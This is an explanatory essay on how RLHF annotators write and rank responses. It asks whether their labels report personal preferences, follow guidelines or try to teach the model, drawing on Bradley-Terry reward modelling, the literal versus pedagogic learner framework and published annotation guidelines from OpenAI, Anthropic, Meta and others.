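# Do the people who write and rank responses for language models teach the model or report their preferences?

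## Reporting a preference and teaching a model

A language model is a program that generates text by predicting which word is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a very large collection of existing writing. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the model at that stage as mostly reproducing the patterns in its training text, including harmful and biased ones. To turn it into a usable assistant, developers train it further on data from people. Some of these people write example answers, and others compare the model's answers and choose the better one. Training on these choices is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to ideas from economics, philosophy and optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system toward a goal.

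Training methods treat the choices of annotators, the people who write and rank responses, as samples of what they prefer. But annotators know, at least in outline, that a model will learn from their work, so they may choose an answer for its effect on the model.

Suppose an annotator is comparing two responses to a user who asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. Response A, invented for this comparison, says in one sentence that the pumpkin bursts. Response B is a paragraph that begins by denying that anyone could predict the outcome accurately, discusses the cannonball's size, weight and density, and ends with a list of possibilities, including that the pumpkin is obliterated. Response B closely follows a real output. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT,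 gives that output as an example of a model hedging where a plain answer would do.

An annotator who chooses response A over response B may like A more. They may also be following guidelines that favor answers that get to the point, even though they enjoyed the longer response. Or they may think the model hedges too much and choose A to teach it to stop. The training data records the same choice in all three cases.

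### Two kinds of data and where they go

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used their work in two stages of training. In the first, the contractors wrote demonstrations, which are complete answers that show the model what to do, for about 13,000 prompts. Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the model until the contractors' words become a likely continuation of each prompt. This trains the model to imitate the words without using the contractors' reasons for choosing them. If a contractor explains something more fully than they would to a friend, to help the model learn, the model also learns to explain things that fully.

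For the second, the contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, which gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. These comparisons trained a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and training shifted the language model toward answers with higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version.

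That last step explains why a click could teach the model anything. The annotator judged one paragraph about a pumpkin, but the reward model generalises from that judgment and thousands of others to questions no annotator has seen. A click against a hedged answer about the pumpkin may lower the scores of hedged answers about tax or medicine.

Developers have changed their training methods since 2022. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular alternative, trains the language model on the comparisons without a reward model, though Coyne argues that nearly all the questions about annotators still apply. Lambert reports in *Lecture 2* that strong models now write most of the example answers used in fine-tuning, but that developers still need people for unfamiliar tasks such as professional work in healthcare and law. For comparisons, Lambert in *Preference Data* considers the balance between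 human and machine judgments in the latest models unknown.

### The comparison formula

Most reward models rest on one formula for how people choose. Write r(A) for the score of response A and r(B) for the score of response B. The probability that a person prefers A is then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r(A) - r(B)))}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half that an annotator chooses A over B. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. If 75 out of 100 annotators choose A, and nothing else constrains the two scores, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 75/25, or about 1.1.

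Bradley and Terry published the formula in 1952, and the Elo ratings of chess players work on the same principle. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied it to training neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where people compared one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The formula predicts that people almost never choose wrongly when one option is far better than the other. Because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious, Christiano and colleagues added an assumption that the person has a 10% chance of answering at random.

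This assumes, as Christiano and colleagues state openly, that the score is a hidden quantity that explains a person's judgments. The chance that someone clicks A depends only on how good they think the two responses are, plus some noise. The formula has no term for what the annotator expects the model to learn or for the written guidelines. If the 75 clicked A because they liked it, the gap of 1.1 measures liking. If most of them instead clicked A to break the model of a habit, the fitted gap is still 1.1, and training still treats it as the quality of A. Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", which seems right, but it is an open question what the formula approximates when annotators have something other than liking in mind.

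The field's vocabulary can mislead. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, calls the person in its formula a "stochastic teacher". This person makes random mistakes but does not choose answers for their effect on the learner, and so is not teaching in the sense used here. *B-Pref* also warns that leaving out a person's systematic biases can lead to poor inferences about their preferences.

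In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) divide the assumption into three claims: each person has a preference about the response, the task captures that preference, and combining people's answers recovers the true signal when they disagree. Other researchers had already disputed the third claim, so Ghafouri and colleagues challenge the first two. They accept that the assumption holds well enough when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, have stable views, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one probably meet these conditions.

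### Different routes to a click

The pumpkin pair is useful because different motives would lead an annotator to choose different responses. Suppose the annotator finds B slightly better when reading the two responses without thinking about any model.

A literal annotator clicks B, following their own judgment of the responses regardless of what the model will learn from the click. They may click A by mistake, and the formula allows for that.

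Now suppose the developer wants straight answers to simple questions, and the annotator has repeatedly seen the model qualify its answers. The annotator still thinks B is the better text, but clicks A because they expect that choosing B would strengthen the habit. A pedagogic annotator like this one picks the answer they expect to teach the model best.

Guideline compliance means answering as the developer's written instructions require, whatever one's own preference. If the instructions put brevity first, the annotator chooses A. If they say to reward admissions of uncertainty, the annotator chooses B, which this annotator prefers anyway, so the choice doesn't show whether the annotator was following the instructions or reporting a preference. The InstructGPT contractors were told to reward epistemic humility. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why their model hedged so much,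 although they did not test this.

A strategic annotator misstates a judgment to pull the model toward their own aims and away from those of other annotators or the developer. For example, if the developer wants cautious answers but the annotator finds caution tiresome, the annotator might choose A despite judging B better, hoping to make the model blunter. The pedagogic annotator also chose A to influence the model, so the difference is whether the developer shares the annotator's aim. If the developer changes its goals, the same choice can go from strategic to pedagogic, or the reverse.

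Some interfaces record how strongly a person prefers one answer, which can give the strategic annotator another way to influence training. Early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale, but, as Lambert notes, training reduced each rating to a win or loss, so an exaggerated "much better" counted no more than a mild preference. Training for Meta's Llama 2 did use the strength of the preference, requiring a larger gap between the answers' scores when the annotator rated them further apart. Llama 3's developers dropped this after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

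The last case is the annotator who has no view. They don't care about pumpkins, either answer would do, and the task requires a click, so they choose A because it is on the left. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Converse's 1964 work on public opinion, which found that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Respondents seem to answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations are salient. Constructed preferences can also waver, but they still carry some information about what a person takes into account.

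In one pair from Lambert's lecture, the user wants to know in one sentence why the sky is blue. One response explains that air molecules scatter the shorter, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. The other says it is due to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". Almost any annotator would choose the first response, unless they were hostile or not reading. We can't infer an annotator's motive from such pairs, and the formula's assumption does little harm there. The assumption causes more trouble with pairs like the pumpkin one, where each response has merits.

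An annotator's motive to shape the future model can come partly from the question they are asked. Coyne sorts the questions developers might ask by the role they give the annotator. "Which best fits company policy?" asks the annotator to extend the designers' own judgment to a new case, and the designers may overrule the answer whenever they disagree with it. "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" asks for evidence, which designers cannot reasonably ignore. "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" gives the annotator some authority over how the system behaves. A person who answers that last question with the future model in mind is doing the task as asked, and a developer who reads the answer as a personal taste in texts is mistaken.

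### A walk on the grass

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) defines teaching precisely, in the setting of robots that learn what people want by watching them. In its example, a person shows a robot the way to a goal that can be reached over pavement or over grass. The robot knows that the pavement is always fine and has to work out whether the grass is.

A literal walker only wants to reach the destination. If grass is allowed, the two routes are equally good, and the walker takes each half the time. If grass is forbidden, the walker keeps to the pavement. A pedagogic walker wants the robot to learn whether grass is allowed. This walker always crosses the grass if it is allowed, because only crossing it would show that, and keeps to the pavement if it is forbidden.

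The robot sees one walk, on the pavement, having started with even odds. If it takes the walker to be literal, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{allowed} \mid \text{pavement}) = \frac{\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2}}{\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \times 1} = \frac{1}{3}$$

A robot that reasons this way is a literal learner. A pedagogic learner takes the walker to be teaching, and puts 0 where the literal learner put the chance of a pavement walk on permitted grass:

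$$P(\text{allowed} \mid \text{pavement}) = \frac{\frac{1}{2} \times 0}{\frac{1}{2} \times 0 + \frac{1}{2} \times 1} = 0$$

The pedagogic learner learns more from the same walk because it assumes that, if walking on the grass were allowed, the walker would have done so to show it. Since the walker stayed off the grass, the learner concludes that walking on it is not allowed.

Either learner can be wrong about the walker. If grass is allowed and a literal walker takes the pavement, as they will half the time, the pedagogic learner becomes certain, wrongly, that grass is forbidden. The opposite error is milder. When a pedagogic walker avoids forbidden grass, a literal learner still leaves a one-in-three chance that grass is allowed, but this falls to one in nine after three pavement walks. Milli and Dragan prove that, whenever person and learner share the same payoff, treating a teacher as literal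 never does worse than treating a literal person as a teacher.

"Always" is an idealisation. Milli and Dragan themselves call it unrealistic to expect people to pick the single most informative demonstration every time, and they work with a softer rule, in which the walker chooses a route in proportion to how strongly it would convince a literal learner of the truth. *Showing versus Doing* (2026), a paper that Ho and colleagues first presented in 2016, contains a general version:

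$$P_{\text{showing}}(\text{route} \mid \text{truth}) \propto P_{\text{literal learner}}(\text{truth} \mid \text{route})^{\alpha}$$

The exponent α sets how hard the walker tries to teach. When the grass is permitted, a literal learner who sees the walker take the grass gives probability 1 to its being permitted, and one who sees the walker take the pavement gives it 1/3. With α = 1, the walker therefore takes the grass three times out of four. The table gives the remaining results for a learner who knows which kind of walker it is watching.

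| Walker | Chance of a pavement walk when grass is allowed | Learner's probability that grass is allowed, after one pavement walk |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Teaching, α = 1 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Teaching, α = 2 | 1/10 | 1/11 |
| Always the most informative route | 0 | 0 |

So teaching is a matter of degree, and a learner that corrects for it needs information about how much people are teaching, as well as whether they are.

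Milli and Dragan define the literal person as someone who picks a demonstration with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. When there are only two options, this is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula for comparisons. A standard reward model is therefore a literal learner. Like the robot, it assumes that people choose this way, but it finds the single best-fitting set of scores, whereas the robot weighs every possibility.

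A pedagogic learner for language models would need a different formula, one that includes the annotator's beliefs about the model. Small versions exist in other settings. *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022) describes artificial tutors that adapt their demonstrations to show what they mean and artificial learners that infer what the tutor is trying to convey. It reports substantial gains over ordinary learning from demonstration, and points out that ordinary methods treat a tutor's exaggerations as poor performance. Supervised fine-tuning is cruder still because it involves no inference about what the writer wanted. Applied to the pedagogic walker's routes, it would produce a robot that crosses the grass every time, which the walker did not want.

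### What the annotator cannot see

The walker in the example has two advantages over someone who labels text for a living. The walker knows what the robot is unsure about, and can pick any route.

Annotators rarely see the model that learns from their judgments. The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task, were not familiar with the algorithm, and answered a typical query in three to five seconds. Ouyang and colleagues say that their annotators could not see the context in which a prompt or an answer would appear. For a time they also asked annotators whether an output was potentially harmful, but they stopped because the answer required too much speculation about how people would use the output. To teach, annotators would have to speculate further, about what a reward model will infer from their choice and what the language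 model will then do.

Annotators also get little feedback that could correct the guess. Lambert describes contracts under which the data arrives in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, with the developer hoping for a visible improvement in the model by week four or five. An annotator does not find out the next day how a choice affected the model. Annotators do see outputs, and since developers prefer to collect comparisons on their own current models, someone who works full time on one project may come to know that model's habits well. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team small and full-time, and answered its questions in a shared chat room. An annotator working in those conditions could form a view of what the model needs. That view would still be based on the model's behaviour, without the knowledge of the learner's uncertainty that was available in the case of the robot and the grass.

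The developer also chooses the pairs. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and sent people the clips on which those models disagreed most, in order to inform the algorithm. An annotator who wants to make a point can do so only when a pair allows it. If both answers about the pumpkin are hedged, the annotator can't use a click to tell the model to stop hedging. Lambert stresses that the winner is only better than the alternatives on the screen. Annotators can express more by ranking nine outputs than by choosing between two, and they can express the most by writing a demonstration, because they pick every word.

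Two results from Christiano and colleagues show how hard it is to recover people's motives even in a simple setting. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, they told the contractors to prefer clips in which it was standing upright. The robot learned better from these human labels than from artificial labels that followed the true reward exactly. Here the developer did the teaching, since the contractors were following an instruction. Christiano and colleagues report no such instruction for the driving game Enduro, yet the contractors tended to favour any progress toward passing other cars, and the agent trained on their choices beat one trained on the game's own score. The contractors may have been encouraging a beginner step by step. Or a car that was catching up with the traffic may simply have looked better to them in a clip of a second or two.

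## What annotators are asked to do

Christiano and colleagues told the contractors who labelled clips of Ant, a simulated robot, to prefer clips in which it was upright. Someone who saw those labels without the instruction might conclude that the contractors had chosen to teach the robot to stay upright. Readers can make the same mistake with labels on text. Before guessing at annotators' motives, it helps to know whom the developer hired, how it worded the question, how it checked the answers, and what happened to people who failed the check.

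Developers publish little about what they ask annotators to do. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. The fullest descriptions, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, date from 2022 to 2024, and the largest developers may work differently now. Documents from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe research datasets or contain a supplier's advice to its clients.

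### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne argues that developers use annotators in three roles, usually without saying which, and that each role requires its own hiring, wording, checks and calculations.

In the role Coyne calls extension, annotators stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. A good annotator answers as the designers would. In the evidence role, annotators know something the designers do not, such as the right dose of a medicine or what a community finds offensive. In the authority role, annotators get to decide how the system behaves because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. He thinks a lone annotator lacks this authority, and that a group has it only if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer consents to its decisions.

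| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about a community's views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to choose | People likely to reproduce the designers' judgments | People with the relevant knowledge | A representative group, or good judges of local opinion | A random or representative sample of the public |
| Sample wording | "Which best fits company policy?" | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" |
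| How to check | Compare with the designers' own answers, or with other annotators | Compare annotators with one another | Neither comparison is suitable | Neither comparison is suitable |
| How to combine answers | The majority answer will usually do | The majority answer is defensible | Keep the percentages | A question of fairness, with majority rule as a starting point |

The argument for taking the majority answer on matters of fact goes back to Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. If each annotator is right 70% of the time and they make mistakes independently, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. The gain disappears if they all make the same mistakes, as they might when they are all guessing what one checker wants. On community opinion, a majority answer discards information. If 60 people in 100 find a joke offensive, the label "offensive"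 leaves out the 60% figure, which is what the developer wanted to know.

An annotator can do any of these jobs perfectly without reporting their own preferences. In extension, they report the designers' preferences, and in the jobs in the table's third column, they predict other people's.

### Wordings that invite teaching

Some instructions are so vague that they could apply to any role, such as Coyne's example, "Evaluate whether this output is offensive." Others direct the annotator to consider the future model, and this difference in wording can reverse a label.

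Suppose a user asks for the words of a popular song and the lyrics contain a slur. An annotator may find the lyric offensive, believe that most people would agree, and still think that a model should be able to quote it to someone who asks. This annotator would say yes if the developer asked whether the output is offensive, and no if the developer asked whether the system should be unable to produce it. The annotator's opinion is the same in both cases, but a model trained on the first answer learns to avoid the lyric and a model trained on the second does not.

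Coyne gives two further wordings under authority. One asks whether an output is offensive enough that the system should not be able to produce it, so the annotator has to weigh the offence against the loss of the ability. The other addresses the annotator as a representative of the community and asks "how would you weigh the importance of helpfulness and harmfulness?" Both call for a general policy, so to answer well the annotator has to think about cases beyond the one on the screen, which is most of what teaching requires. Questions about company policy, truth or popular opinion don't require this, although an annotator may do it anyway.

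Coyne's argument is about how people would respond, and he offers no experiment on annotators to support it. He cites survey research in which small changes in wording substantially changed answers, and he calls for studies of how instructions affect annotation. Ouyang and colleagues called for much the same in 2022.

Extension can also pass on teaching that started with the designers, as it did with Ant. A contractor who rewarded epistemic humility because OpenAI asked for it passed on OpenAI's lesson without needing a view about what the model lacked.

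### OpenAI's rules

Coyne places InstructGPT under extension, and Ouyang and colleagues come close to saying so. They write that they were aligning the model partly to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They also list influences on their contractors' answers, including the instructions, who gave them, and the fact that the work was paid.

The researchers therefore had job candidates flag sensitive passages and rank model outputs, and compared the results with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, and named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The researchers applied soft cutoffs of 75% agreement and a writing score of 6, then made the final choice by judgment. Coyne objects that the self-assessment belongs to the evidence role, because it is meant to find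 knowledge that the designers lack, while the agreement tests screen out people who see things differently from them.

OpenAI's published instructions come from the final evaluations of the model. A helpful output answers the question the user meant, does not ramble, and does not assume that "football" means American football. A truthful output refutes a false premise. If the user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for example, it is misleading to reply that the matter is unclear. When these aims conflict, annotators should normally rank the more truthful and harmless output higher. They may prefer the other output if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medicine or loans. In borderline cases, they should ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

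During the labelling of training data, helpfulness ranked above truthfulness and harmlessness, the reverse of the priorities in the evaluation. Given a fluent answer that solves most of the user's problem but contains an error, and a duller answer that is accurate, a contractor who worked on both stages could properly choose the first in training and the second in the evaluation. Their own taste need not have changed, or even affected either choice.

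Coyne thinks that instructions like these leave annotators unsure whether to apply the company's standard, the community's or their own. He calls the result fragmentation and suggests that it partly explains why annotators so often disagree. This criticism seems to apply less to OpenAI than to most companies. Coyne quotes the sentence telling annotators to check that outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless, but the document then defines each word with examples, and contractors could ask the researchers about hard cases.

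In a voluntary, anonymous survey of the contractors, all 19 respondents agreed or strongly agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, and 17 thought the pay was fair. This is a small sample of volunteers answering their employer, so the results may be biased in OpenAI's favor. They also don't settle Coyne's suspicion that a confused annotator might be unable to articulate the confusion. The published results cover clarity, enjoyment, repetition, pay and whether people were glad to have done the work, but not what the contractors believed their rankings would do to the model, which bears on whether they were teaching it. Coyne calls for interviews with annotators about their experience of the work, and these could include that question.

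### Your own view or a rule

*Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) adapts part of OpenAI's document but gives annotators a very different job. They move a slider from 1 to 8 to show which of two responses is more helpful, where "helpful" means "whatever answer you personally find more useful". The few warnings concern obvious faults, such as a response that only promises to do the task or one that breaks off mid-word. Annotators who don't know the subject may do some light research or skip the item.

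In 2022, Röttger and colleagues called an annotation task descriptive if annotators give their own views and are welcome to differ, and prescriptive if they must all apply one rule. Two people who choose differently may both have done a descriptive task well, but in a prescriptive task their disagreement means that one of them misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap.

The distinction changes what we can infer about teaching from a label. The annotator who slightly prefers the long, hedged answer about the pumpkin but clicks the one-sentence answer is departing from Lambert's instructions. Teaching is one possible explanation. Under OpenAI's published rules, which discourage overly long answers, the same click may be what the job requires.

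Developers can also turn a descriptive task into a prescriptive one without rewording it. If they ask annotators for personal views and then dismiss those who disagree with the researchers, the annotators who stay will tend to be those who already agreed or who worked out what the researchers wanted.

### Anthropic's open definitions

Anthropic came closer to a descriptive task in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The company largely let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would do as well as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. Coyne interprets this as the evidence role.

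Anthropic recruited mainly on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. It identified the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the data and judged them on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, on the theory that people who wrote well would also choose well. It did not filter workers for agreement. When researchers and workers later judged about 320 of the same comparisons, they agreed about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. That is a poor result if the workers were meant to extend the researchers' judgment. It is less alarming if Anthropic wanted independent views, though the disagreement could equally come from carelessness.

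Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only helpful and honest responses. The workers still often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, though they could have found this out by clicking. So annotators may not follow an instruction, especially when following it takes extra effort and nobody expects them to check facts.

At each turn of the conversation, the response a worker chose became the one they continued from, so they might also pick a response because it led somewhere interesting or made the next message easier to write. Neither reason is a judgment of quality or an attempt to teach the model.

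For the harmlessness data, Anthropic asked workers to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then choose the *more* harmful of its two responses. Nobody would think these choices show that workers like harmful text, because the instruction is plain and the developer knows to reverse the label. A rule favouring more humility or more thorough comments affects labels in the same way, but its effect is much harder to spot in the data.

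### Strength scales and edits

Anthropic left out of its training any comparison where the worker had chosen the weakest available preference. It counted all the others equally, however strongly the worker preferred one response.

Meta also recorded how strongly annotators preferred one response over the other. For Llama 2, it collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the share of pairs annotators marked as negligibly better or unsure rose dramatically over those weeks, while strong preferences became rarer. It attributes this to the models improving, which left annotators choosing between two good answers. That is plausible, but Meta was also adding annotators, and the existing ones were getting used to the work, so changes in the annotators may explain some of the trend. Whatever the cause, more of the later labels concern close pairs,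 where a motive other than liking can most easily affect the choice.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a four-level scale for how much better one response is than another, from marginally to significantly better. Meta trained on pairs from the top two levels and discarded the rest, so annotators who want a judgment to count have a reason to overstate it. Meta also asked annotators to improve the response they had chosen, either by editing it or by prompting the model to revise it. Some items therefore have three ranked responses, with the edited one first, the originally chosen one second and the rejected one third.

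An edit gives the developer more information than a choice between answers. If an annotator chooses the long pumpkin answer and then deletes its opening claim that nobody could predict the outcome, the developer learns which part was at fault, but not whether the annotator disliked the sentence, was following a guideline against hedging, or wanted to teach the model not to write such sentences.

Meta's developers also corrected some of the model's habits themselves. To make it less apologetic, they looked for overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and balanced how often these appeared in the training data. An annotator who marked down apologetic answers to break the same habit would have added to a correction they probably didn't know about.

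### More recent instructions

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset from NVIDIA, required three to five independent annotators for each item and used a graded scale. In addition to its standard guidelines, it asked annotators to penalise responses in the wrong language and, for programming tasks, to assess whether the code had enough comments and followed established style. A reward model trained on this data may well favour commented code. Because annotators were told to look for comments, that would be weak evidence that programmers like them, and weaker evidence that the annotators were trying to teach good habits.

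The design also gave annotators little chance to teach a model. The responses came from 17 models, and the two in each pair came from different models, so an annotator could not watch a single model repeat its mistakes over weeks, as OpenAI's full-time contractors could.

Guidelines can govern written work just as closely. *Writing great instructions*, a guide from Mercor, which supplies annotators to AI developers, recommends a style guide covering formatting, structure and tone, including how formal, humorous or enthusiastic the writing should be. It also advises clients to collect the questions annotators keep asking and turn the answers into a reference section. If a demonstration reads as though its author were setting a good example, its style may come from a document like that.

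*PrivacyAlign* (2026), which concerns what personal information AI agents disclose, shows how many steps can now go into a single label. The researchers recruited annotators through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave them guidelines and a practice example before the real items. For each pair of responses, annotators marked what each one leaked or omitted, chose the better one and explained why in writing. After submitting their answers, they saw an AI-generated analysis of the two responses and could revise what they had written or chosen. The researchers had also added warnings about contradictions and a minimum length for explanations after small trials.

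Collecting an annotator's answer before showing them the analysis is a sensible precaution. The revised answer is harder to interpret, because the annotator may have noticed a real oversight or may have deferred to what looked like the official account. A developer who keeps both answers can at least see where people changed their minds. The written explanation also helps, though annotators who must reach a minimum length may come up with reasons for a choice they made without any.

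### What the checks reward

Developers often check annotators' work with gold-standard items, which are questions whose answers the developer has already decided. They can mix these items into the work without marking them, and keep or drop annotators according to their scores.

Suppose a developer hides 20 of these among an annotator's tasks and requires 15 correct, the same 75% that OpenAI used as a soft cutoff in hiring. If the annotator matches the gold answer with probability p on each item, the chance of passing is

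$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=15}^{20} \binom{20}{k} p^k (1-p)^{20-k}$$

Suppose an annotator's own judgment matches the developer's 65% of the time, close to the agreement Anthropic found. If they answer honestly, they pass about one time in four. Suppose also that, after reading the guidelines and seeing a few corrections, they can guess the developer's answer 80% of the time. They would then pass four times in five by answering with the guess. They don't know which items are the hidden ones, so it is safest to answer every item that way.

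This is what the developer wants in an extension task, but in a task that asks for personal views, the check replaces those views with something else. Removal can also hurt the annotator. *PrivacyAlign* reviewed annotators whose work attracted many flags and, when it confirmed low quality, deleted everything they had contributed. It also dropped obviously rushed work and, after review, answers marked "unsure". Dropping unsure answers is a reasonable way to clean data, but it gives annotators who expect it a reason to claim views they do not hold. Ghafouri and colleagues find signs of such non-attitudes in real training data.

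Anthropic found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, where it could pay by the hour. Workers on Mechanical Turk, who were usually paid per task, produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of the total. Workers paid per task lose money if they take time to consider what a reward model will learn from their choices.

None of these arrangements rewards teaching. A choice that would improve the next model but differs from the gold answer counts as a mistake, and the developer can't credit one annotator with an improvement that comes from thousands of labels. Annotators who teach on their own initiative therefore put themselves at a disadvantage. Some may still do it, since people often care about their work beyond what it pays. But where the developer checks answers and acts on the results, annotators are more likely to be guessing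 what the checker wants.

### Asking for the criterion

Developers can avoid some of this guesswork by asking people to write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response that a person or another model uses to score responses. Coyne describes two related practices. In 2022, DeepMind's researchers asked annotators whether responses broke particular rules, such as a rule against offering financial advice. In constitutional AI, developers write fairly specific principles, and a language model compares responses in place of annotators. In one variant, a group chosen to represent the public writes the principles instead.

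Someone who writes "answer simple factual questions in one sentence" is telling the model what to do. The developer does not have to guess from a click on the pumpkin pair whether the annotator disliked long answers or wanted to discourage them. A written criterion can still mislead, because people may write down stricter standards than they apply when reading, and a strategic annotator can write a self-serving rule as easily as choose a response for self-serving reasons. But the developer can see the rule, and can reject it or ask its author what counts as a simple question.

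### Which idealised labels the job explains

Annotators often seem to prefer responses that are more careful, modest or thorough than the ones people enjoy reading. Their instructions can explain much of this, without assuming that they are trying to teach the model. OpenAI's contractors rewarded humility because they were told to, and NVIDIA's annotators looked for comments in code because the guidelines asked them to. Where a style guide sets the tone of written answers, annotators who follow it would produce uniformly warm and orderly demonstrations.

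The motive is harder to identify when the instructions ask for a personal view, as Lambert's do, and annotators still choose the worthier response over the one they like. They may be teaching, but they may also want to look conscientious to whoever reads the labels, or sincerely believe that an assistant should meet a higher standard than a friend. That belief is a preference about the response itself, so anyone who acts on it is still a literal annotator.

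The idea that annotators teach the model is most needed to explain labels that depart from both the instructions and the annotator's own judgment, in a direction that depends on what the model currently gets wrong. For example, an annotator might mark hedged answers down more and more severely as a project goes on, even though the guidelines stay the same and the annotator still finds those answers perfectly good. A developer would still have to be sure that the guidelines hadn't changed. Ouyang and colleagues revised theirs throughout the project as they gave feedback and changed their minds about what to measure, so a shift that looks like annotators responding to the model may only reflect new instructions.

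## How teaching changes a written demonstration

An annotator who writes a demonstration can tailor all of it to the model. Suppose a user asks how to get mould off bathroom tiles. An annotator might text a friend, "Spray on diluted bleach, leave it ten minutes, rinse, and keep the window open." For a model, the same annotator might thank the user for the question, set out six numbered steps, explain the purpose of each, warn against mixing bleach with ammonia and offer further help. The developer sees only the long version and has to guess which parts the annotator thinks a good answer needs and which they added to teach the model.

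### What writers add for the model's sake

Extra structure is the easiest addition to see. A writer may use headings and numbered steps that a friend wouldn't need, hoping that the model will learn to organise its answers. They may also write out mental working. Someone who knows at once that a 15% tip on $80 is $12 might explain that 10% is $8, half of that is $4, and together they make $12, so that the model learns the method. But a style guide of the kind Mercor recommends can require the headings, and a developer who sets a minimum length will get extra steps from people with no interest in teaching. Writers who edit a chatbot's answer will probably keep its layout.

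A writer may also include a warning or a refusal to show the model how it is done. They might never warn a friend about ammonia but think a model should do so habitually, or they might write a full, courteous refusal of a request they would ignore in ordinary life. Often, though, the writer is following the developer's guidelines. A stock warning is also an easy way to reach a length target, and it may come with text the writer copied from another model. Teaching is the better explanation when the guidelines don't call for the warning and the writer wouldn't want it in most of the finished model's answers.

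Politeness is weak evidence of teaching, since most people are more polite to strangers than to friends and the user is a stranger. Teaching can make a writer sound more or less certain. A writer might drop every "I think" to give the model a clean example, or add doubts they don't have because the model is overconfident. Instructions can have both effects, as OpenAI's request for epistemic humility did. Writers who adapt an encyclopedia entry or a chatbot's answer also take on its confident tone without deciding to, and some may add qualifications to reach a word count.

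A writer can show contrast only across several demonstrations. Someone who can choose the prompts might pair "How do I kill a frozen program?" with "How do I kill my neighbour's dog?", answering the first and refusing the second, so that the model learns which kind of request to refuse. Similarly, people in gridworld experiments visited more kinds of safe tile than they needed to when they knew a learner would watch them. A length target wouldn't lead writers to contrast cases like this, but a guideline that asks for difficult cases would, and so would a language model that drafts prompts in pairs.

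A researcher could separate the effect of teaching from these other causes by having the same people answer the same questions twice, once for someone who wants the answer and once as training data, with the same guidelines and length limit both times. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell from a numbered list why its writer used one.

### Fine-tuning copies the rate

A human pupil can discount a teacher's emphasis. An apprentice whose teacher mentions goggles in every lesson doesn't conclude that every conversation should mention them. Supervised fine-tuning has no step that discounts emphasis, so whatever the writer repeats to stress a point becomes more frequent in the model's answers.

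The effect on a warning is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose that a fraction q of the demonstrations end with a warning, that nothing in the question predicts which ones, and that the model gives a warning with probability p. The average training loss for that decision, which fine-tuning tries to reduce, is

$$L(p) = -q \ln p - (1-q) \ln(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest when the model warns as often as the demonstrations do. If warnings appear in 60% of demonstrations, a model that warns 60% of the time has a loss of about 0.67, and one that warns 20% of the time has a loss of about 1.05. Training would therefore push a model that already warned 20% of the time toward 60%, even if the writer wanted 20%.

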